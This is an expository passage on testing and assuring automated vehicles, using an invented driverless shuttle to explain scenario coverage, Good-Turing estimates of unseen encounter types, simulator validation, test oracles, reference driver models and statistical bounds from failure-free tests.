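Engineers can also check whether their categories account for everything in a set of recordings. De Gelder and colleagues tried this with highD, a collection of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one and looked for ten categories of scenario, such as another car cutting in. They found more than 200,000 scenarios, but about a quarter of all moments in the recordings belonged to none of them. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise coverage to 100%.

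The missing quarter was useful because it showed them where to look. The 100% figure is less informative, since the two categories "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would also achieve it. It also doesn't measure what the recordings lack. If a tree hid a pedestrian from the drone, the moment still counts as covered. De Gelder and colleagues treat such omissions as a separate problem, which they call completeness. They leave open how to measure it, and how to measure whether an ODD covers the conditions a vehicle meets on the road.

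Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that replaying recordings as tests is generally equivalent to testing at random, and that every new system needs new test cases. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that changes lanes into a narrow gap and gets too close to another vehicle. A more cautious version of the software would stay in its lane, so the same recording would no longer test a lane change. The shuttle's engineers have the same problem after every update that changes how the shuttle drives.

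### Triggering conditions and ISO 21448

A list of triggering conditions gives a measure closer to the safety claim. For the shuttle, the list might contain heavy rain, a wet road it does not recognise, wet leaves, and dark coats against dark vans. If each condition has its own scenarios, the engineers can say they have tested every weakness they know about.

They also need to know how often the conditions arise during encounters, which can differ from how often they arise overall. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that ISO 21448 requires engineers to account for this dependence between conditions and encounters when they use exposure in a safety argument. If it rains heavily for 1% of the shuttle's driving time, but people step out twice as often during that time, about 2% of the encounters happen in heavy rain.

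ISO 21448 sorts scenarios in two ways, by whether the engineers know about them and by whether they cause hazardous behaviour:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead on a dry road. | A pedestrian steps out five metres ahead. |
| Unknown | Nobody has thought of the situation, but the shuttle would cope. | Nobody has thought of the situation, and the shuttle would not cope. |

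A scenario's row shows whether the engineers know about it, and its column shows whether the shuttle handles it safely. Driving at 8 m/s in heavy rain was an unknown hazardous scenario until the engineers identified it using the causal model, which made it known. The lower speed limit then made driving in heavy rain known and safe for a pedestrian 12 metres ahead. A software update can make a scenario hazardous again, and this can go unnoticed until someone repeats the test.

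According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard aims to make the set of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible and suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. Engineers must evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and the risk from unknown ones with statistical tests. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the standard's example for automatic emergency braking. Engineers use field data to find the rate of rear-end collisions without the system, require the hazardous event to be rarer than that, and calculate how many kilometres of data they need. This kind of calculation gave 11.5 million km for the shuttle's top claim.

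None of the coverage measures can show whether the scenarios are enough, because each is a fraction of a list the engineers wrote. Testing all 1,048,576 combinations would still leave out electric scooters, which are missing from the environment model. The engineers need an estimate of how much of the street's traffic their list omits.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Statisticians have a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which ecologists use for species they have not yet found. The Good-Turing estimate is

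probability that the next observation is of an unseen type ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ the number of types that occur exactly once among them.

Suppose the shuttle's engineers have recorded 5,000 encounters on the route, counting every occasion on which another road user came into the vehicle's path. They sort the encounters into types and find 25 types with only one example each. The estimate is then that 25 / 5,000, or about 0.5%, of future encounters will be of a type they have never recorded.

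This works because 25 of the 5,000 encounters are of a type that no other encounter in the records shares. Each of those 25 would have been of a new type if it had come last, so the probability that the next encounter is of a new type is about 25 in 5,000, or 0.5%. The count varies by chance, and another 5,000 encounters might easily contain 18 or 32 such types, which would give 0.36% or 0.64%.

The estimate requires three assumptions, and each can fail on an ordinary street:

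- Traffic stays the same. If a company starts renting out electric scooters after the recordings end, the 0.5% does not include them.
- The records are independent. If three cameras film the same man on stilts and the engineers count him three times, his type no longer has a single example, and the estimate falls although they have learned nothing new.
- The engineers fix the way of sorting encounters into types before they look at the result. Otherwise they can obtain almost any figure they like.

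The same 5,000 encounters could give any of these results:

| Sorted by | Types with one example | Estimated share of unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| road user, hiding place, distance, rain and clothing | 25 | 0.5% |
| the same, without clothing | 10 | 0.2% |
| road user only | 0 | 0% |
| every recorded detail, so that no two encounters are alike | 5,000 | 100% |

If the engineers ignore clothing when they sort encounters, a person whose carnival costume hides the shape of their body counts as an ordinary adult. The estimate then improves, even though the detector is no more likely to recognise the costume. The engineers should therefore sort encounters by everything that could plausibly change how the shuttle behaves, and report their sorting rule alongside the 0.5% figure.

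Data from other fields show the same effect. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to types with too few examples and measure the share of all observations in those types. They tested it on 1,533 five-second recordings from sensors worn by two people. When they divided 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, the number of types rose to 44 and then 78, and the share of observations in types with too few examples rose as well.

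Pal and colleagues also report that about 95% of observations belong to types with fewer than five examples, both in a second set of movement data and in 275 hospital admissions. This agreement is weak evidence of a general law, because they divided the movement data even more finely to get this result. They present the measure as a Good-Turing method, but they calculate it from the observed share of each type, which is zero for a type nobody has seen. The results therefore leave out unseen types, and the true shares could be higher.

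### Has every type turned up?

The Good-Turing estimate gives the total share of unseen types. Hauer and colleagues instead ask whether any single type above a certain frequency could still be missing. They treat this like the problem of working out how many packets of football stickers it takes to collect every player. They add an imaginary type with an assumed probability to the known scenario types. They then draw types at random until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times to find how many draws are enough in, say, 99% of cases.

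One example uses an invented distribution of 45 motorway types and gives the imaginary type a probability of 1 in 10,000. An engineer then needs 46,561 scenarios for a 99% chance of seeing every type. An engineer who has collected 50,000 without finding a new type can stop looking for types that common. If the imaginary type has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the number needed rises to 512,982.

Hauer and colleagues conclude that there is a 99% probability that no such type exists. Strictly, their calculation shows only that such a type, if it existed, would probably have appeared by now. They acknowledge that the samples must be independent, that the probability of the missing type is hard to choose, and that more recordings from flat country will reveal little about what happens in the mountains.

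For the shuttle, a type that accounts for one encounter in 1,000 has a less than 1% chance (e⁻⁵) of being missing from 5,000 independent records. A type that accounts for one in 10,000 has a 61% chance of being missing. The unseen 0.5% therefore probably consists of many rare types, so the engineers cannot remove it by adding one scenario.

Whether a dataset is large enough also depends heavily on how its scenarios are sorted. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort about 14,000 scenarios from highD into 64, 128 or 253 categories. For a missing type with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a confidence of 95%, they calculated that a complete dataset would need 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. The 14,000 or so scenarios are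 therefore more than enough with 64 categories but less than half of what is needed with 128.

Roßberg and colleagues' result can be reconciled with the finding by Hauer's team that the number of types made no difference, though Roßberg and colleagues see a contradiction. That finding applied when the imaginary type was rarer than all the known ones, and finer sorting creates known types that are rarer still. In the Hauer team's own example with many rare city types, the number needed also rose from about 3,000 to 46,007.

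The motorway figures are only approximate, because Roßberg and colleagues ran fewer simulations than their method required. They had also balanced the data to make staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right about equally common, so the frequencies are not those of a real motorway. Their broader finding, that there is still no reliable way to choose the right number of categories, is more important for the shuttle.

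### How long the tail is

Catalogues of rare road hazards suggest how difficult such estimates are. In *Systematizing the Unusual*, Czarnecki (2026) combined a list of things found on and around roads with words such as "unsecured", "illegal" and "exploding" to produce about 100 hazardous conditions. He then searched public recordings, mostly from the United States and Canada, for examples of these conditions and kept finding new ones. The catalogue now has 347 conditions, with 893 videos and 344 images.

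More than two-thirds of the conditions therefore came from recordings, although the work started with a detailed model and help from language models. A longer search of the model might have found more of them. The total also depends on how finely one divides the conditions. For manholes alone, the examples include bouncing covers, fires, explosions and a pedestrian climbing out. Some of these are more common than they sound. Czarnecki cites nearly 4,000 calls to the New York City Fire Department for manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018.

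He describes the catalogue as incomplete and warns that the number of videos does not show how common a hazard is, because people upload what is striking. The catalogue is good evidence that a model will omit real hazards, but the shuttle's engineers cannot use it to work out how many they will meet on their route.

The length of the tail determines whether more recording will help. Two very different streets could both produce the shuttle's 25 types with one example:

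| | Shorter tail | Longer tail |
|---|---|---|
| Rare types on the street | 82, each 1 in 10,000 encounters | 5,000, each 1 in a million encounters |
| Share of encounters of unseen types | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Types expected to occur exactly twice in the records | about 6 | almost none |
| Further encounters needed to halve the unseen share | about 7,000 | about 690,000 |

The engineers should therefore also report how many types occur twice. If there are hardly any, recording for another year will probably change little.

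### Coverage of the model and coverage of the world

Supporters of coverage argue that engineers do not need to test every situation. A shuttle that stops for a pedestrian 12 metres ahead will generally also stop for one 12.1 metres ahead, so engineers can group an unlimited number of concrete scenarios. In *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, Hungar (2021) derives all potentially relevant tests from a finite number of logical scenarios and proposes exploring those scenarios in a way that guarantees coverage of the critical cases.

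Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, accept that the number of possible scenarios is "virtually infinite". They propose connecting the databases of many organisations so that manufacturers can search them together and measure how well the scenarios they find cover an ODD, including its rare scenarios. They also point out that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a system not to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and that statistics can help determine which scenarios are foreseeable. A manufacturer therefore doesn't have to anticipate every possible scenario to meet that requirement.

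The argument against relying on coverage is that unforeseen scenarios may be both dangerous and too expensive to find. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if there are very many rare triggering events, finding enough of them to be confident may be economically infeasible, even when all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the vehicle is safe. Pooling databases does not solve this if each street has its own rare events. Grouping similar scenarios is also risky with a neural network, which can get one image right and a nearly identical one wrong.

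Coverage of a model cannot by itself show how much of the world the model contains. It is more useful for revealing gaps in testing than for showing that testing is complete, because 60% coverage proves that part of the model is untested, while 100% may only mean that the categories are vague. Recordings from the place where the system will operate can help show how much the model leaves out. This is easier for the shuttle than for a fleet that drives all over a city, because its engineers can record the exact street on which it will run. Their main remaining doubts are about changes in traffic and the way they sort encounters.

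Even on that street, the supporters' argument from foreseeability does not fully support the shuttle's top claim, which counts every collision, including those nobody could have foreseen. The 0.5% therefore belongs in the safety case as an open item, along with the sorting rule and the dates of the recordings. The 0.5% is a share of encounters, not collisions, so the risk it poses depends on how often the shuttle safely handles situations it has never been tested in.

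## Running the scenarios and checking the simulator

The engineers of the invented shuttle have more scenarios than they could ever run with a real vehicle. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) cites a calculation that gave 10³¹ possible test cases for one set of driving scenarios, and 120 million even after a method was used to reduce the number. Most runs must therefore be done in a simulator. A pass there supports the safety claim only if the real shuttle would also have passed and the rule for passing fits the claim.

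### What each test bench controls and distorts

A test bench is the equipment on which a test runs. Hardware in the loop falls between pure simulation and a real vehicle. In this setup, the shuttle's own computer receives signals from a simulated street.

| Test bench | What testers control | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | everything, including the rain and the moment the pedestrian steps out | images, tyre grip, computing time, people's reactions |
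| Hardware in the loop | the same | images, tyre grip, people's reactions |
| Test track | speed, the path of a dummy, water on the road | people's reactions, the surroundings |
| Public road | the route and the time of day | the outcome, if a safety driver brakes first |

Computing time matters for the shuttle because it has only 0.3 metres to spare when a pedestrian appears nine metres ahead on a dry road. At 8 m/s, it covers those 0.3 metres in 0.04 seconds. If the simulation runs on a faster computer than the shuttle's, the shuttle can pass a test that it would fail with its own computer. Hardware-in-the-loop testing would reveal this.

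Tests on a track use real tyres and cameras but a dummy pedestrian. Fremont and colleagues tested a car with a dummy that hesitated, and wanted it to start moving when the car reached a set distance. Their equipment could not do this, so someone started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half a day for about 25 runs.

Tests on public roads involve real pedestrians, but testers cannot ask one to step out into the road. The shuttle meets a pedestrian who does this once every 500 km, so one vehicle driving 200 km a day would need 250 days to collect 100 encounters. The engineers also could not choose the pedestrian's distance or coat.

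Steimle and colleagues argue that engineers should choose a particular configuration of a test bench for each test, not just a type of bench. A simulator may offer a simple and a detailed model of how the vehicle moves, and the simple one may be good enough for some tests. In heavy rain at 5 m/s, the shuttle stops 3.8 metres before a pedestrian who appears 12 metres ahead, so an error of half a metre in the simulated stopping distance does not change the result. In the dry run at nine metres, the same error could change the result, so the simulation would not be reliable enough. Experts usually choose a configuration by judgement, then check it by comparing graphs of simulated and measured data by eye. Steimle and colleagues consider this too subjective for a safety argument.

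### One run, several verdicts

A test oracle, the rule for passing a run, may look for a collision, a low time to collision (the remaining distance divided by the closing speed), a broken rule, or a worse result than a careful human driver would achieve. Different oracles can disagree about the same run. In the dry run at nine metres, the shuttle drives at 8 m/s and stops 0.3 metres before the pedestrian's line of travel:

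| Test oracle | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| no collision | pass | The shuttle stops in time. |
| time to collision never below 1 second | fail | It falls to 0.3 seconds. |
| braking never harder than 3 m/s² | fail | The shuttle brakes at 6.9 m/s². |
| as much room as a reference driver at 8 m/s | pass | The reference driver hits the pedestrian. |
| as much room as a reference driver who had slowed to 5 m/s | fail | The reference driver stops 1.4 metres short. |

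The reference driver here brakes as hard as the shuttle but takes 1.15 seconds to start braking. That delay comes from a driver model in UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which was not written with pedestrians in mind.

Real track data show the same effect. Fremont and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if the pedestrian dummy came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre, and six of their 23 runs failed. If they had instead required a time to collision of at least 1.5 seconds, six runs would also have failed, but not the same six. The run in which the car hit the dummy would have passed, because its time to collision never fell below 2.1 seconds. The car had been inching forward before it hit the dummy, and dividing a short distance by a very low speed gives a long time. Another run, in which the car's centre stayed at least 2.8 metres from the dummy, would have failed because its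 time to collision fell to 1.3 seconds.

The distance rule is also flawed, because it measures from the car's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre and the side only 0.95 metres, so a pedestrian 2.4 metres from the centre may be 30 centimetres from the bumper or nearly a metre and a half from a door. The rule fails both runs, although only the first was a near miss.

A shuttle can also perform badly and still satisfy an oracle that checks only for collisions, for example by never leaving its depot. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, criticise virtual testing for concentrating on collision avoidance and outline a framework that evaluates driving behaviour more broadly. The engineers should keep the rule that the shuttle must stop before the line for the claim about pedestrians, and use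 the limit on braking for the claim about passengers. They have to settle both criteria before the first run.

### Testing the reference drivers

Regulation 157 contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver. Manufacturers can use them to decide whether a human could have prevented a collision, for example when another car cuts into the lane. In the simpler model, the driver starts to react once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane, waits 1.15 seconds, and then brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. In the other model, the driver predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the risk.

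Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. They reconstructed each cut-in from video and replaced the human driver's braking with the models' responses. If nobody had reacted, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash.

The simpler model reacted in 34 cases. It braked later than the human in 27 of these, typically by half a second, and crashed in three. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly, but the model's delay stays the same however urgent the situation is. The predictive model never crashed and braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases. In five of those, it braked more than two seconds earlier, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

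The human drivers had no crashes partly because the researchers used only near-crashes, so the difference in braking times is better evidence. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues believe the group was average or slightly less safe than average. A careful driver should have braked earlier than these drivers did, so the simpler model probably falls even further short of its purpose than the comparison suggests. It is harder to say how much of the other model's early braking is excessive.

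Engineers will class some preventable collisions as unpreventable, and excuse the vehicle, if the reference driver brakes too late, and they will demand more than a careful human could do if it brakes too early. How the scenario is described can also affect the comparison. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares how the same reference drivers perform in recorded situations and in simplified versions defined by a few parameters. Whether the simplification changes the outcome depends on the type of scenario, the driver model and the criterion.

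A stricter check tests the model in a situation it wasn't fitted to. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) fits a driver model by hand to two kinds of conflict. Then, without changing any parameters, it compares the model with human data from a third kind, in which a car fails to give way at a junction. The shuttle's engineers would need the same kind of check for people stepping out from behind vans.

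Another option could be to assess real drivers instead of simulated ones. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a method in which expert assessors judge human drivers during real trips, so that engineers can work out acceptable ranges for quantities such as following distance. So far the method has a proof of concept for following another car on a motorway. A proposal for UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, without presuming that any one approach is better.

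### An argument for the simulator

"The simulator is realistic" has the same defect as "the detector is robust", since no result could refute it. The engineers can make a narrower claim: if the invented shuttle stops in simulation for an adult who steps out 9 to 30 metres ahead, it also stops on a track. They can then divide the claim among the parts of the simulator:

| Part | Sub-claim | How to check it |
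|---|---|---|
| Sensor models | The detector misses the simulated pedestrian in the same conditions in which it misses a real one. | Film a person beside a van, rebuild the scene in the simulator and run the detector on both. |
| Vehicle dynamics | Simulated and real stopping distances differ by less than the room to spare. | Brake on dry and wet tracks. |
| Other road users | Simulated pedestrians step out, hesitate and turn back as people on the route do. | Compare them with recordings of the street. |

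A sensor model needs to match the pattern of the real detector's misses as well as their average rate. Suppose the detector misses frames at random in simulation, but on the road it misses many frames in a row when a pedestrian wears a dark coat. The shuttle will then have time to brake only in simulation.

The hardest part of simulating other drivers is how they react to the tested vehicle. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) trained a driver model on each of 3,279 recorded lane changes and then put it in the same conditions. In 41.7% of cases it crashed or left the road. The model came from research on vehicle controllers that predict other drivers, not from a test simulator, but a simulator with such drivers would produce many crashes that were not the tested vehicle's fault. The opposite error is more dangerous for a safety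 case, because the shuttle could make mistakes and still pass if the simulated drivers always braked in time.

Op den Camp and de Gelder extend validation to the scenario database, the sampling methods and the obstructions on a test track. If the shuttle's engineers use a low screen instead of a van to hide the dummy, the shuttle's cameras may detect the dummy's head before the dummy steps out.

Regulators now expect some of this argument in writing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an amendment to the UN rules that requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. The amendment was part of the text submitted for the vote in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes draft guidance on the rules, which also covers how to assess a simulator's credibility.

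### How far simulated results carried over to a track

Fremont and colleagues compared whole simulated runs with runs on a track. They simulated 1,294 cases, of which 2% were unsafe, and chose seven to repeat with the real car. Two of the seven had been unsafe in simulation, and five of their eight track runs were unsafe, compared with one of the 15 track runs for the five safe cases.

A false pass is a run that passes in simulation but fails in reality. One in 15 is a rate of about 7%, but 15 runs are too few to rule out a rate as high as about 28% at 95% confidence, even if the runs were independent. The team also picked three of the five safe cases because they were close to unsafe ones, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a simulated pass would be false in ordinary traffic.

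Individual runs differed more than the totals suggest. In the false pass, the car's centre came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. In five track runs of another case, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. To separate errors in the simulator from errors in moving the dummy, the team replayed the dummy's measured movements in the simulator, running each of four cases five times. The simulated and real paths of the car were still about a metre apart on average. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. Fremont and colleagues concluded that they could use the simulator to find promising track tests but not to derive guarantees about the real car.

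The collision happened after the software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Four of the other five unsafe runs resulted from poor planning, such as switching between yielding and overtaking, and one from a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. The driving software dates from January 2019, so the percentages are weak evidence about current vehicles. The procedure is still useful because it involves comparing the verdicts that a safety case depends on, then looking for the part of the simulator that caused any difference.

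### A simulator of British airspace

Project Bluebird is a partnership of Britain's air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It has built a digital twin, a simulator based on operational data, in which AI systems learn to direct aircraft and are tested. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out an assurance case for the claim that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses.

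The case has four strands. In the first three, the team compares its stored data with the real world, the twin's replay of past flights with the stored data, and predicted flights with the replay. The fourth covers the connection to the AI controllers and how people assess them. Making the comparisons in this order helps the team locate errors. If a replayed aircraft already has the wrong route, the prediction software did not cause the mistake. Eleven lower-level claims support the strands, and the case also records the twin's limitations. For example, it cannot yet simulate holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as one to fly at exactly that speed.

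Such a case becomes difficult to make for descending Boeing 737-800s. Controllers do not know an aircraft's exact weight or how quickly its pilot will respond, so the twin generates a range of possible descents. Keane and colleagues compare these with real flights kept out of the training data. The share of aircraft that have finished descending by a given time differs between the twin and the real flights by up to about 16 percentage points. By another measure, the typical difference in descent time is about 32 seconds.

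The team sets no fixed limit for these measures. It starts by checking whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of its model improve on old ones. The team can therefore measure accuracy but has no oracle for whether it is "sufficient", and Keane and colleagues state that they do not yet claim to have assured the twin. Elsewhere they do set limits, requiring average predictions to beat the industry's standard model and a language model that writes traffic scenarios to pass every benchmark for the simplest kind of traffic. The shuttle's engineers can set a limit more easily, because they can work out how large an error is acceptable from the margin in each scenario.

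Keane and colleagues also ask whether anyone can assure a simulator separately from the AI it tests, since the two may behave differently together. This problem arises whenever the shuttle's developers retrain the detector. The new version may depend on details of the rendered images that didn't affect the old one, so the engineers would have to repeat the comparison of filmed and simulated pedestrians.

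### Learned simulators

In a conventional simulator, programmers write the equations for braking and the rules for pedestrians. A learned simulator makes varied streets easier to produce but has no such equations for an assessor to check. A brief from Stanford's AI institute, quoted in Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, describes its errors as "a counterfeit of physical reality that can look flawless while being wrong." The commentary offers no measurements, but it sensibly argues that anyone deploying a system trained or tested in such an environment must first validate the environment for that use, because one error can spread to every system that relied on it.

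Simulated images can look realistic even when the physics is wrong. A generated video of the shuttle in heavy rain could have convincing puddles and reflections while the shuttle stops from 8 m/s in 9 metres instead of 16. A viewer cannot see friction, but the engineers can test for this error by generating stops from several speeds and measuring the distances. Doubling the speed should quadruple the distance travelled after the brakes are applied.

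They also do not show how often a situation occurs. A simulator trained on clips that people found worth saving will generate too many strange events, while one trained on ordinary drives may generate too few. Matching the mix of real crashes does not solve this. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a generator of crash scenarios, and compares its output with real crashes sorted into five broad categories and 16 detailed types. In the developers' own evaluation, CrashSim came closer to the real distribution than the other methods they tested. This is useful for choosing which kinds of crash to study, but the distribution gives only each type's share of crashes, not how many kilometres are driven between them. A driverless shuttle may also crash in different ways from the human drivers in the records.

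A simulator's mistakes about causes are the hardest to notice, and they can occur even when the video looks good. Suppose that people in the training recordings step out mostly when traffic is slow, because they wait for gaps when it is fast. A learned simulator may reproduce this pattern even for a pedestrian behind a van who cannot see the traffic. When the engineers raise the shuttle's speed, fewer pedestrians step out, and the engineers could conclude that driving faster makes the street safer. To check, they can rerun the scenario and change only the speed. If the hidden pedestrian now stays on the pavement, the simulator is wrong about what causes people to step out.

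Learned simulators are safer to use for finding failures than for counting passes. If the shuttle fails in a generated scene, the engineers can rebuild the scene on a test bench they understand better and discard it if it was impossible, but a pass gives them no reason to recheck the scene.

### Repeating 300 scenarios on the track

The hypothetical shuttle's engineers draw 300 encounters at random from those that the shuttle would meet on its route and has passed in simulation. They repeat each one on a track, and the shuttle stops in time in all 300. This gives 95% confidence that the share of false passes is at most about 1%, by a calculation that the next section explains.

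The bound applies only because the engineers sampled scenarios in the proportions the shuttle would meet them and the results were independent. If they had chosen 300 easy cases, or repeated one case 300 times, finding no false passes would not limit the share of false passes on the route. Choosing the 300 most difficult cases would be better for finding faults, but it would not give a percentage for ordinary operation either.

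Random sampling also leaves rare conditions almost untested. It rains heavily for 1% of the shuttle's driving time, so only about three of the 300 runs will have heavy rain. Even if half the simulated passes in heavy rain were false, all three track runs would succeed one time in eight. The engineers therefore need a separate set of runs in heavy rain, and should not simply add them to the 300.

Even a false-pass share of 1% would be far too high for the shuttle's top claim. With one encounter every 500 km, the shuttle could fail to stop in time once every 50,000 km. If one such failure in ten led to a collision, the collision rate would be about 30 times the allowed one per 15.4 million km. Lowering the bound by testing alone is slow. At the pace of Fremont and colleagues, 300 runs take eight people 12 working days, so a bound 30 times lower would take them about 360 working days.

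Comparing the simulator with the track also cannot reveal errors that both share. A simulated pedestrian on a fixed path and a dummy on a rail both keep moving whatever the shuttle does. The simulator and the track can therefore agree in all 300 runs and still be wrong about what happens when a person sees the shuttle, stops in front of it and then steps back towards the van.

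## What passed tests allow one to conclude about safety

The engineers of the invented shuttle repeated 300 simulated passes on a track, saw no failure, and concluded with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of their passes are false. The same calculation works for any series of passed tests. If a system fails each test with probability *p* and the tests are independent, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

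*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A system with a failure probability above about 1% per test would have less than a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. For 3,000 tests, the same holds for a failure probability above about 0.1%.

The 95% only describes how rarely a bad system would have passed, not the probability that the system is good enough, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose 1,000 teams each build a shuttle. Ten of the shuttles never fail, and the other 990 fail one test in 100. After 300 tests each, about 49 of the bad shuttles still have no failures. An assessor who picks at random from the shuttles with no failures will therefore pick a bad one about five times out of six.

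### What driving alone can show

Under this rule, the shuttle must drive 11.5 million km without a collision to support its target of less than one collision per 3.85 million km. If one collision occurs, the required distance rises to about 18 million km.

A shuttle that only just meets the target has a 95% chance of at least one collision in 11.5 million km, and so of failing this demonstration. It would have to be about 13 times safer than the target to have an 80% chance of no collisions.

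Deaths are rarer than collisions, so supporting claims about them takes even more driving. Zhao and colleagues use a rate for American drivers of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle matches this rate takes 275 million miles without a fatal event. The vehicle would again have to stay unchanged throughout.

### Adding up the risk for the shuttle

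Scenario tests leave out the long stretches in which nothing happens. To turn their results into a risk, Op den Camp and de Gelder multiply the exposure of each scenario by the probability of a crash and the severity of its consequences, then add up the products over the whole ODD. The shuttle's top claim counts all collisions alike, so its engineers can leave out severity. But they need two further terms, because some passes in the simulator may be false and some situations are missing from their list:

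risk per km = *e* × (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *f* + *u*)

Here *e* is the number of encounters per kilometre, *w* is the share of encounters in each class, and *p* is the failure probability in that class. *f* is the share of false passes, and *u* is the share of encounters whose type nobody has recorded. The engineers assume that the shuttle fails in all of these encounters.

In the invented example, another road user comes into the shuttle's path once every 50 km, so *e* is 0.02. One in ten of these encounters is a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The shuttle has 95% of its encounters on a dry road and the other 5% in heavy rain or before the road has dried. Suppose the engineers have solved the problem of pedestrians who appear closer than nine metres, and the shuttle now passes all 3,000 simulated runs in each class. The track tests gave an upper bound of 1% for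 *f*, and the engineers' recordings gave an estimate of 0.5% for *u*.

| Source of risk | Calculation | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.001 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Heavy rain | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.001 | 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| False passes | 0.02 × 0.01 | 20 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Unseen types | 0.02 × 0.005 | 10 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | 32 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ collisions per km is about 1,200 times the target rate. It equals one collision in about 3,100 km, or one every 16 days at 200 km a day. If only one failure in ten led to a collision, the rate would still be more than 100 times the target.

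The tests cannot rule out a rate as high as one crash every 16 days, although the shuttle may be far safer than that. The sum also leaves out collisions without an encounter, such as scraping a parked van on an empty street.

The table shows where more work would help. Doubling the number of simulated runs would lower the total by only 3%, while doubling the number of track runs would lower it by 31%. Even an unlimited number of simulated runs would leave a total of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

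If the simulator were perfect and the list of situations complete, the engineers would need about 231,000 failure-free runs in each class to reach the target. The shuttle would have the same number of encounters in 11.5 million km, so scenario testing avoids the driving between encounters but does not reduce the number of encounters needed. At one minute per run, a computer could do both classes in under a year. But getting the false-pass term alone down to the target would require 231,000 runs on the track, which would take about 37 years at 25 runs a day.

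They could halve the number of simulated runs by drawing them at random from both classes in their real proportions, because the limit would then apply to the average encounter. But, as on the track, they would then need a separate set of runs for heavy rain.

Without further argument, the engineers can be only 85% confident, rather than 95%, that all three limits in the total (dry road, heavy rain and false passes) hold, because each has its own 5% chance of being wrong. To restore 95%, they can require about 98.3% confidence for each limit, which replaces 3/*n* with about 4.1/*n*. The 0.5% for unseen types is an estimate rather than a limit, but it is based on the pessimistic assumption that the shuttle fails every time it meets something new.

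### Making dangerous encounters more common

Most simulated encounters are uneventful, so engineers can use importance sampling to make dangerous ones more frequent and then correct the failure rate for this. Suppose a pedestrian turns back in the middle of the road in one encounter in 1,000, and the shuttle fails in 1% of these cases and in no others. It then fails once in 100,000 encounters. If the simulated pedestrian turns back in half of all runs, a failure appears about every 200 runs. The engineers multiply each failure by the real frequency of turning back divided by the simulated one, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 10,000 runs they would see about 50 failures and calculate a rate of 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 100,000, which is the correct rate. Failures appear 500 times as often as in ordinary simulation.

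*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to whole streets of simulated traffic. At each moment, for each action a nearby driver might take, the program multiplies how often drivers take it by how likely it is to cause a crash. It then makes the most threatening vehicle more likely to drive dangerously, while all the others behave normally. The correction is the same as in the shuttle example, except that the program multiplies together the ratios from every step of the run.

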